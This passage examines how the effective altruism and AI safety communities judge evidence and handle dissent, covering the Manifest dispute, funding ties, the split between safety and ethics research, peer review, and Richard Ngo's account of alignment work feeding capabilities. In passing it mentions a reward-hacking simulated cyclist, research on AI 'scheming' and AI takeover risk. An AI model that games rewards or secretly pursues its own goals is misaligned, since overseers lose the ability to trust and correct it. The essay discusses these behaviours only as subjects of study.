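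*Smuggled assumptions in “declining epistemic quality”* objected that this complaint assumed it is easy to tell who reasons well and that good reasoners usually agree. The author, who supported wider outreach, thought the complaint sounded like a way of calling newcomers stupid, and that anyone who believed they were should say so openly. The author still agreed that the quality of discussion had fallen.

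The defender replied that he meant norms, not people. He argued that if one group joined a physics department and an equally intelligent group joined a multi-level marketing scheme, they would soon reason very differently. Another commenter suspected that members said "epistemics" to be polite, when naming bad posts and their authors would have been clearer. A third blamed the movement for recruiting too many people without teaching them its customs.

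These explanations imply different remedies. If newcomers reason worse when they arrive, the movement could recruit more selectively, but that would not help if its norms were making good reasoners worse. The agreement that standards had fallen rested mostly on memory, because nobody in the exchange offered a measure that could settle the matter. One such measure would be how often authors in 2015 and in 2023 estimated costs and benefits, answered the best objection or corrected a mistake.

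### The argument over Manifest

In June 2024 the company behind Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, held its forecasting conference, Manifest, in Berkeley. Critics called several of the speakers and guests racist. One was Richard Hanania, a political writer who had once written for white nationalist websites under a false name. Many members of the EA community attended, though Manifest was not an EA event, and others argued about it for weeks on the EA Forum.

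Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that power struggles over AI would become too complicated for the movement to navigate well, so its advantage would have to be truth-seeking. Readers endorsed this by 42 votes to 22. On another thread, a member said that even associating with scientific racists drove away the kind and able people the movement needed. Readers endorsed that comment too, by 41 to 16, so the votes don't show that either side prevailed.

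Defenders of the conference argued that it is hard to exclude offensive ideas without losing valuable ones. They cited Peter Singer, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had all said things that most people found repugnant and had all taught the movement something. Opponents replied that worrying about AI or wild animals had merely seemed odd, while racism contradicts the principle of giving everyone's interests equal weight. One opponent objected less to the topics than to who discussed them and how, and doubted that a community would find more truth by driving considerate people away. Another member pointed out that truths are of little use to a movement that nobody else will listen to.

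Merton's universalism is a rule for judging claims. It doesn't require organisers to invite every speaker, since an invitation also confers status. But organisers who exclude someone should know whether they are doing it because the person's claims are false, because other guests would suffer, or because the publicity would be bad. The first two reasons would apply equally to an obscure club. Bad publicity matters more as a movement gains influence, so it could lead organisers to exclude people they would once have invited.

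Moskovitz wrote on the forum that welcoming people with fringe opinions had come to seem "a kind of purity test", and that he preferred to focus on the unpopular truths he thought most important. This mattered more coming from him than from another member, because he was the movement's largest donor and his foundation was withdrawing from several causes at the time.

### Before and after the money

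The best candidate for a changed standard is signing criticism of powerful members. Kuhn did so in 2013. Cremer and Kemp considered anonymity in 2021 but decided against it, the critic of Bankman-Fried used a pseudonym in 2022, and *Doing EA Better* appeared anonymously in 2023. Four prominent examples do not establish a trend, especially when many contest entrants signed their work. The Future Fund also did not start the problem, because Cremer and Kemp wrote their paper before the fund launched and some of the anonymous authors had been worried since 2017. Years of dependence on one main funder are a likelier cause.

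Colleagues did much of the work of enforcing norms. Cremer and Kemp say that senior scholars tried to block publication of their paper on behalf of funders who later said they had no objection. Forum readers also took part by downvoting the comment about Bankman-Fried.

What advocacy required of members changed over time. In 2017 CEA avoided mass audiences to reduce the risk of distortion. By 2022 the movement had a bestselling author and a celebrity donor, and after the crash, to protect their causes, many members stopped using the movement's name.

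There is too little evidence to say whether the money made predictions worse. Missing the danger to the Future Fund was a serious failure, but it was only one event.

The effective altruism movement has started to grow again. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in the first year of its 2025–26 strategy. AI has become more central to the movement, and 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). The Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Expected share sales by AI companies could bring the movement tens of billions of dollars (Dina, *Tech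 IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, 2026). Recording members' forecasts, and their public criticisms of those companies, before the money arrives would help researchers measure its effects.

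## How does AI safety decide whose work counts?

In 2022 five researchers at Princeton University began studying who worked on AI safety and how these people produced knowledge about it. One of the researchers, Shazeda Ahmed, recalled in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), treats effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and alignment researchers as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

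### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that four kinds of activity reinforce one another: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on reducing the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety research that other members post online. Forecasts and prizes can strengthen this cycle. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is near gives people a reason to change careers, and a prize shows newcomers which questions the community considers important.

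The cycle did not depend on any single donor. When the Future Fund collapsed, members already had jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they kept influencing how other people discussed AI.

The study describes one community and has no comparison group. Chemists also learn from older chemists, publish in chemistry journals and hire each other, so the paper can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed is openly critical of the AI safety community. On the podcast she called many of its fears speculative and complained that its leading figures never have to discuss what society would lose if they were wrong. But she also described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists a companion project by the same group on how alignment researchers work.

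Somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong and got three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find its main point. The poster replied that it was someone else's paper, and the other comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed whether the community's practices reinforce one another. Readers may have ignored the argument because it came from outside, but three comments are too few to tell, and the complaint about the writing was fair.

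### The line between safety and ethics

Ahmed and colleagues left out AI ethics, although many people see it as AI safety's rival. Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the fields apart. Many ethics researchers think the focus on existential risk takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to guide changes to a model.

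To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They filtered the results, linked co-authors, and dropped anyone with only one paper, which left a network of 4,564 people.

If people from two groups of similar size paired at random, about half of collaborations would stay within one group, so the 83% they found shows a real separation. But the same paper puts the share at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which is hard to reconcile with 83%. These two figures combine to give 83% only if every collaboration was between people with a definite side. They therefore seem to have left out the many authors who used both vocabularies, or assigned each of them to one side.

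Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, moderately lower than the 21.5% they found after shuffling the field labels at random. They warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

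Their data exclude preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included some in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they define as deliberately refusing to engage. But the scores can't show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. A paper on inspecting a model's internal calculations may have no reason to mention ethics, and it would get the same label.

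Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do so. Another 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, which was more common among safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. They could work on these problems together without first agreeing about extinction risk.

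### What does "safety" cover?

Many AI safety researchers would probably say that their field tries to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that this definition includes research on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy, which many people in the field treat as marginal or as a separate subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the concept researchers think they are using, which philosophers call the "manifest" concept, differs from the "operative" concept, which predicts how they apply the term. In practice, researchers often describe the goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, or treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

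They think the field should adopt the broad definition in practice. Funders and governments would then compare projects by how much harm each could prevent, instead of ruling some out by topic. They also note that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult as experts.

The history of nanotechnology suggests that broadening the definition of "AI safety" could divert money from the field's original problem. Nanotechnology's broad definition attracted researchers who wanted the funding attached to the word, and little of that funding went to the original problem. A broader definition of AI safety would also not settle the hardest question, which is what to fund, because a funder who thinks extinction is likely would still spend most of its money on preventing it. A narrow definition is reasonable if people state it openly, but an organisation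 misleads the public if it asks for support to prevent harm from AI and then considers only catastrophes.

Politicians use the word "safety" in both ways. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill that concentrated on mass casualties and major financial damage. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups can cooperate on it without agreeing on what it means. This helps to build coalitions, but it also lets each group believe that the others have accepted its priorities.

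The narrow meaning has become more influential as the field has grown. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. About 78% of the ethics papers discussed direct harm to society, but only 11% of the safety papers did. Race came up in just 8 of the 2,182 papers on safety.

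Part of that contrast comes from the method. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper on racial bias in chatbots would normally count as ethics. Silva has better evidence from AI companies' safety policies, which set out what would make a company delay a model or add safeguards. Most of these policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no such threshold for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. At most companies, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger the safety policy, although other company rules or the law might apply.

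### Forum posts, company reports and peer review

AI safety researchers also have to decide which results in their own field to trust. Many of them publish on LessWrong or their employers' websites, where readers can comment but no independent referee has to approve the work. In most sciences, a journal or conference sends a paper to other experts before accepting it.

Universities helped to create this separate system. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who waited for universities to take an interest might have lost a decade of work.

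Another reason to avoid journals is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a model is little use if it appears after the company has replaced that model. Peer review in computer science also has faults. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many of them hand the job to ChatGPT that a leading conference has publicly condemned the practice.

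These arguments justify publishing before review, but not skipping review altogether. They also do not fully explain why researchers skip it. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not submitting to machine learning conferences. Only one had to do with speed, which was that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. They also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they did not know how to write such papers.

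Critics think the separation has led to avoidable mistakes. According to Transformer, some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They say the newcomers tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage properly with mainstream academic conferences and journals. The article also cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares research on scheming to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better evidence for that reason. Neither complaint shows how often such mistakes occur, or whether peer review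 would have caught them.

Insularity is not unique to AI safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that AI papers funded by large technology companies are more insular than other AI papers.

Companies also review their researchers' papers before publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering and commented mostly on appearances, not accuracy. The employee said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish, and that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous account, but if it is right, outside referees could not correct the bias, because they would never see the missing papers.

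Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research the article criticises. Transformer still published the article and disclosed the connection in it.

### What insiders thought in 2023

Some senior people in the field already agreed with parts of this criticism. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked each what big mistakes the community had made. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports no consensus, but common answers were that the community relied too much on theory, was too insular and lacked independent thought. Other interviewees said it had put people off with extreme views, ignored policy, helped the leading AI companies race each other, or campaigned for an unhelpful pause in AI development.

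McLean chose people who were senior, varied in opinion and background, and easy to reach. Everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the respondents criticised it. A reader of the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, suspected that some of these complaints were aimed at the people making the others. That is plausible, since someone who blames the community for helping AI companies may well be blamed by someone else for demanding a pause. If so, the answers show how divided the field was, and are weaker evidence that it was learning from its mistakes.

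Several of the complaints are now out of date. Published safety research is no longer mainly theoretical, and 94% of the safety papers that Silva classified relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a standard test. Critics now have reason to make nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers measure models a great deal but rarely study the people who use them. The community also has lobbyists and political committees now, so critics can't fairly say that it ignores policy. Ahmed pointed out on Overthink that career advisers had once promoted AI safety partly because few people worked on it, and that this argument no longer held.

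The complaint about insularity is harder to assess. Many more safety papers now go through conference review, and applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years. But the people who train these newcomers still depend largely on a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. Independent thought is even harder to measure, and McLean's interviews provide no baseline for it.

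### An attempt to measure rigour

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of how alignment researchers support their claims. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
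| Disclosed enough for outsiders to examine the work | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Reported results completely | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

Navaie found no cases of independent verification in ten papers. Such verification could mean that another team had repeated the work, an outside auditor had checked it, or outsiders had tried to break it. When a study finds no cases in *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common, but that follows only if the ten papers are typical and he read them correctly. He coded all of them himself, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. He plans to cover at least 30 papers with two coders. If that study found no cases in 30 papers, the upper end would fall to 11.4%.

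Another weakness of the measure is that a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself, because other teams usually test a claim after it is published. A better study would look for attempts to check each claim in the few years after publication. Navaie also has no matching sample from the rest of machine learning, where he says independent replications are uncommon too. His pilot therefore suggests that alignment researchers rarely report outside checks, but not that they are less careful than other machine learning researchers.

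In a separate exercise, he scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table gives three of the four groups averages between 0.75 and 1. A score of 1 means strong checks by the original team and none by outsiders, so the scores still fit his wider point. He also gets the first names of all four of Ahmed's co-authors wrong in his bibliography.

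### A code and its costs

Navaie proposes a code of research norms based on these eight principles. Researchers would announce their plans in advance and release their code and data. They would report failures and conflicts of interest, match each claim to the strength of the evidence, and keep their materials usable. For major safety claims, they would also commission at least one team to try to disprove them, publish critical reviews, and keep a list of what they don't know. The last principle is defined inconsistently, as separating speculation from fact in one place and as explaining how decision-makers should use the result in another.

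The requirements would rise with the stakes. Someone exploring a new idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow the whole code. Researchers could withhold dangerous details from the public if a committee with an outside member approved. The committee's members would sign a public record of what was withheld and why. Funders and conferences would check some papers at random to discourage people from just filling in forms.

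All this takes time and money, and Navaie does not estimate how much. If only one company adopted the code, it would spend that time and money while its competitors moved faster, so he wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the code. He suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute important claims. Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, and 5–10% of that would be $50–100 million, although its total also covers security and fieldbuilding.

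*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, should accept safety claims about frontier AI only with evidence that others can reproduce. A small group of trusted experts could examine dangerous material in confidence. One objection is that companies would publish on their own websites instead. The paper answers that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that regulators give reviewed findings more weight. It may be too optimistic about the appeal of prestige. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Regulators have more power than conferences because they could refuse to rely on claims that nobody outside the company has checked.

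### Weak work or outsiders?

A practice meant to exclude weak work should keep out a poor paper by a famous insider and let in a good one by an unknown outsider. Some of the field's practices do this much better than others.

| Practice | Stops poor work by insiders? | Admits good work by strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by an independent team | Often | Yes, if someone pays for it |
| Conference peer review | Sometimes | Usually, but slowly |
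| Alignment Forum membership | Sometimes | If existing members value it |
| Hiring through acquaintances | Rarely | Rarely |
| Company review for bad publicity | Only by accident | Does not apply |

Independent testing is the fairest method because it examines the claim, whoever made it. But Navaie warns that his code could favour organisations that already have computing power and access to companies' models. A student who can't afford the required tests would be excluded, however good the research. He wants funders to provide computing credits and shared testing tools, and the code would be hard to defend without them.

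To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. This rule treats professors and amateurs alike, which Merton would have approved of. But existing members decide what counts as good research, so a stranger who rejects their assumptions may find it harder to get in.

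Hiring through acquaintances mostly excludes outsiders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Hiring this way saves a small team time, and the team may already know whether an acquaintance is reliable, but it learns nothing about the strangers it turns away.

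The line between safety and ethics sorts research by subject, so it doesn't show which research is better. A specialist funder can support only one side without implying that the other's work is worse, much as a cancer charity doesn't pay for malaria research. But a government that wants advice on harm from AI doesn't have that reason to consult only one side, and it needs to check what its "AI safety" experts mean by the term before it chooses them. Gieryn's work on boundaries gives another reason to check, since those experts benefit when officials accept their definition.

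## What does it cost to disagree inside AI safety?

Someone who works in AI safety has more to lose by criticising the field than an outsider does. They can lose readers, grants, their job, access to AI models, friends and sometimes valuable shares. Much of the evidence for these penalties comes from people who say they experienced or feared them, and outsiders can check only some of it.

### The penalties

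| Penalty | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Low scores push a post down the page, where fewer people read it | Scores are public, voters' motives are not |
| Moderation | Moderators delete posts or restrict their authors | Documented |
| Grants and jobs | Funders and employers choose someone else | One documented withdrawal, otherwise testimony |
| Company control of publicity | Staff need approval to speak or publish | Testimony from former staff |
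| Access to models | A company stops inviting a critical evaluator | Inferred from the incentive |
| Friendship | People keep their distance | Testimony, partly from people who do it |
| Company shares | Criticism threatens the critic's own wealth | One documented contract, otherwise inferred |

LessWrong suppressed some ideas even before the AI safety community had money. In 2010 Yudkowsky removed a post by a member called Roko, who had described a thought experiment that Yudkowsky considered dangerous to read. Roko wasn't criticising anyone, and members still disagree about whether Yudkowsky overreacted.

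Funders seldom explain a refusal, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public withdrawal of support from John Wentworth is unusual. It shows that a funder will act on what a researcher says in public, but not how often funders do so privately or whether they punish criticism of themselves.

Someone who worked in communications at DeepMind from 2018 described the company's rules in a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay on the history of alignment research. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were advised to call such fears alarmism from science fiction and to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing this took months of internal argument, and most of the resistance came from middle managers. The commenter would not say much about DeepMind's distrust of other labs, because the old training in caution was still too strong. This is one person's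 memory, but it fits what a former OpenAI employee told Transformer about OpenAI's reviews.

People who work at the labs also face social penalties. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote under the same essay that a job at a lab badly damages a person's reputation in his circle. Another commenter deliberately tries not to get close to lab employees. Others replied that lab staff have high status in most of the field, so the social penalty for an opinion depends a good deal on who one's friends are.

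In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused anyway. OpenAI later dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

### How "alignment research" came to include better products

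Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, argues that fear of criticising powerful people helped turn alignment research into something close to its opposite. The community had planned to make progress on alignment faster than on capabilities (what AI systems can do), so members judged a project by its likely effect on the balance between the two. Ngo thinks such judgements are easy to bias, because the future could go many ways and a researcher can always find one in which a favourite project helps.

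One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. The researcher John Schulman argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several people who cared about alignment to work on the project. ChatGPT later used much of WebGPT's code.

ChatGPT also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, then the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw this method as a step towards supervising more capable systems. The method also made models much more pleasant to use. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a model trained this way to an ordinary one more than 100 times its size, although the raters' preferences had also shaped its training. Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would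 have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations.

Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

Some researchers defended faster progress by pointing to an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that somebody could later make all at once. They argued that using these up early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people made this argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would keep AI in check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that better algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add computing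 power.

Colleagues seldom challenged these arguments, according to Ngo, because they were afraid of offending powerful people and had a habit of treating opponents as mistaken rather than dishonest. That habit is usually a good one, but it left nobody willing to say in public that a colleague was making excuses. Ngo could not find any criticism of OpenAI that Christiano published while working there, and he adds that he and most of the other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

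While writing the essay, Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's failure to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this out of fear of alienating OpenAI, and he now calls his past self sycophantic. Few people volunteer this sort of evidence. The vote is on record, but his explanation of it is a guess made years later. His account of other people's motives is weaker evidence still, and he says he partly set aside the usual charity in giving it.

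Ngo ends with some proposals for holding people accountable:

- Members should choose as if many others will copy them, which would make it harder to join a company on the grounds that one more employee makes no difference.
- They should state the beliefs behind a big decision, then say publicly when those beliefs prove false or change.
- They should sometimes give up money, prestige or power.

Ngo proposes that individuals, rather than a tribunal, consider how honestly someone discusses past mistakes before working with them or funding them. This would itself be a sanction, and it relies on judging sincerity, which Ngo admits he got wrong with Altman. The second proposal is easier to apply because it leaves a written record. After readers sent him evidence, Ngo also retracted his own accusation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been unwilling to hold back a paper that sped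 up AI.

### Was silence the problem?

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, had offered a different explanation in a comment on the previous essay in Ngo's series. Ngo had praised the early rationalists for their clarity, but Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. He thought that people are bad at strategy and philosophy, and that the early leaders were too. If so, braver criticism of OpenAI would have helped less than Ngo thinks, because the critics' own plans were poor.

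Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He also argued that the plan would at least have failed harmlessly, since its first step was theory. In his next essay he cited Wei Dai's comment as evidence that MIRI had wanted to build advanced AI itself, so the criticism had some effect.

Another reader thought that capabilities had been much easier to advance than alignment, and that any warning about powerful AI would tempt somebody to build it. This could explain why the plan failed even if everyone had been honest, but not why people who saw it failing said so little.

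Some defend the result, saying that Anthropic has done more safety research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and that it may support a pause. Ngo replied that a company can keep making this argument, excusing each new step by the good it will do once it has more influence. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his warning that the community now trusts Anthropic too much, as it once did OpenAI.

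Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI, gave the most detailed defence. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he should change course if they had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harm and almost ignored the benefits. He said today's models could do far more damage than they do, their written reasoning is fairly easy to monitor, and they can help with work that has no simple right answer. Ngo attributed most of this to luck.

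Nobody can rerun history to settle that point, but Ngo's claim is narrower. He says that people kept producing the opposite of what they had intended, and that their colleagues let it pass. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, so Marks doesn't answer him by listing benefits.

Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish. He believes that publishing would have brought the group fame and money. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising funds until 2026, because nobody gets credit for "steps not taken". An outsider can't tell a group that held back a good idea from one that never had it, so funders would struggle to reward this restraint even if they wanted to.

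### Depending on the companies

Habryka has estimated that more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier labs, weighting people by his own judgement of their ability. He thinks the field's views on how hard alignment is and whether the companies are on track come largely from the labs' incentives. He made the point reluctantly, expecting a bitter argument, and said he had other examples that would be more controversial. If the person who runs the forum holds things back there, members with less standing probably do too.

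A salary or shares can change what people say, but Kulveit thinks they more often change what people believe. Few people decide to do harm for money. Their beliefs shift until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful, and he thinks intelligence only gives them better justifications. When one reader replied that some people clearly do put safety before income, Kulveit agreed but guessed that he knew only some tens of people who could do so sensibly.

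In November 2026 Williams extended the complaint to the whole effective altruism movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, he argued that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead.

AI Frontiers has ties of its own, though they don't make Williams wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that has taken millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, launched the magazine in 2025. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic. In the magazine, he has also attacked utilitarians at AI companies.

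One of Ngo's readers expects the problem to get worse. The reader predicted that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, much of it would go to people who socialised with the donors or already had status. Those people would then have jobs to hand out.

Marks's comments are some evidence on the other side. He told Ngo that Anthropic's leaders generally respond to good arguments from safety staff, though he allowed that they might have fooled him. He also wrote that helping one's favourite AI company go faster is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he recommended several employers outside the industry. He probably would not have written that if he felt unable to contradict Anthropic's interests.

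But Marks also said that he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models. Other work makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors. These reasons are common in business, but they keep safety findings from outsiders.

### Critics who think the danger is exaggerated

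Other dissenters think the community worries too much. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the book's method closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and their essay opens by noting that critics say this will destroy the world.

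They complained that the book relied on parables and made no predictions that anyone could check on existing models. They also rejected its claim that engineers will get only one try. They argued that an AI could be far from powerless and still be unable to defeat humanity, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems while AI systems were in that wide middle range, they said.

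A member of the EA Forum liked the essay enough to repost it there, and readers responded to its arguments. One said that some dangers will appear only once AI systems are very capable, so demanding examples from today's models rules out the argument in advance. Barnett and colleagues had argued that evolution can adjust only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network and so gives developers much finer control. Another reader replied that training makes those adjustments by a rule simple enough to fit in DNA, and that developers mostly choose the goals by trial and error.

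A third reader supported the essay's argument by pointing out that researchers had described reward hacking in 1998, though some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting it. The researchers had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

The tone of the dispute was worse than the arguments. One member found the founders' writing "very angsty" but thought some attacks on them on LessWrong had been over the top. Another blamed Yudkowsky, who had recently compared people with long AI timelines to potted plants. This member said that some LessWrong users disliked his manner but mostly complained in private.

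So the founders could get a hearing, though they took some abuse. Their business doesn't need grants from safety funders, so the community has little power over their income. A junior safety researcher who agreed with them would risk more.

### The quarrel over the book

Many people who take AI risk seriously disliked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* said that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retold a story the authors' circle had worked out by 2008. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book's flaws kept it from being an effective warning. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, recommended the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* but objected that the authors often left out the condition that superintelligence be built with anything like current techniques, and implied that any superintelligence would be fatal.

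Soares found it "surprising and sad" that so many people used their disagreements as a reason not to promote the book. He wanted them to say that the situation was insane and the world should stop. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) defended the authors against the charge of breaking the community's epistemic norms and asked readers not to distance themselves from the book over unimportant differences. Vladimir Nesov objected that small disagreements matter because small errors add up, and that nobody should feel pressure to keep quiet about them. Raemon replied that he wasn't satisfied with the paragraph in which he had made that request.

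The scores on that page give some evidence of how readers treat dissent. LessWrong lets people vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, repeatedly criticised the book's arguments. Three of his comments had quality scores of 18, 12 and 11 but agreement scores of −7, −6 and −5, so on balance readers found them worth reading but disagreed with them. Soares's two most popular comments scored 139 and 111. Greenblatt is well known on the forum, and a newcomer making the same points might have done worse.

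Drake Thomas, another commenter, described a subtler pressure. He can still say what he thinks, but he has to show that he belongs first. On LessWrong he makes clear that he doesn't want to race ahead with AI, and among AI enthusiasts he makes clear that he doesn't think doom is certain, so that neither group dismisses him as an outsider.

The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger portrayed him as content to let companies race and opposed to government monitoring of computing power, but MacAskill denied both. He had put the chance of an AI takeover at 1–10% and favoured many partial measures, including ways to slow AI down later, though he leaned towards thinking slightly faster progress now would be mildly good.

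Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had at first taken the summary for a dishonest or careless straw man. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident. MacAskill had called the risk of takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger had read this as a polite phrase that might mean odds of 1 in 10,000. Bensinger also complained that few people seemed to mind when critics misrepresented MIRI. MacAskill had seen people on Twitter say that the community should unite rather than disagree, and thought this "a bad road to go down".

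### What loud criticism can't show

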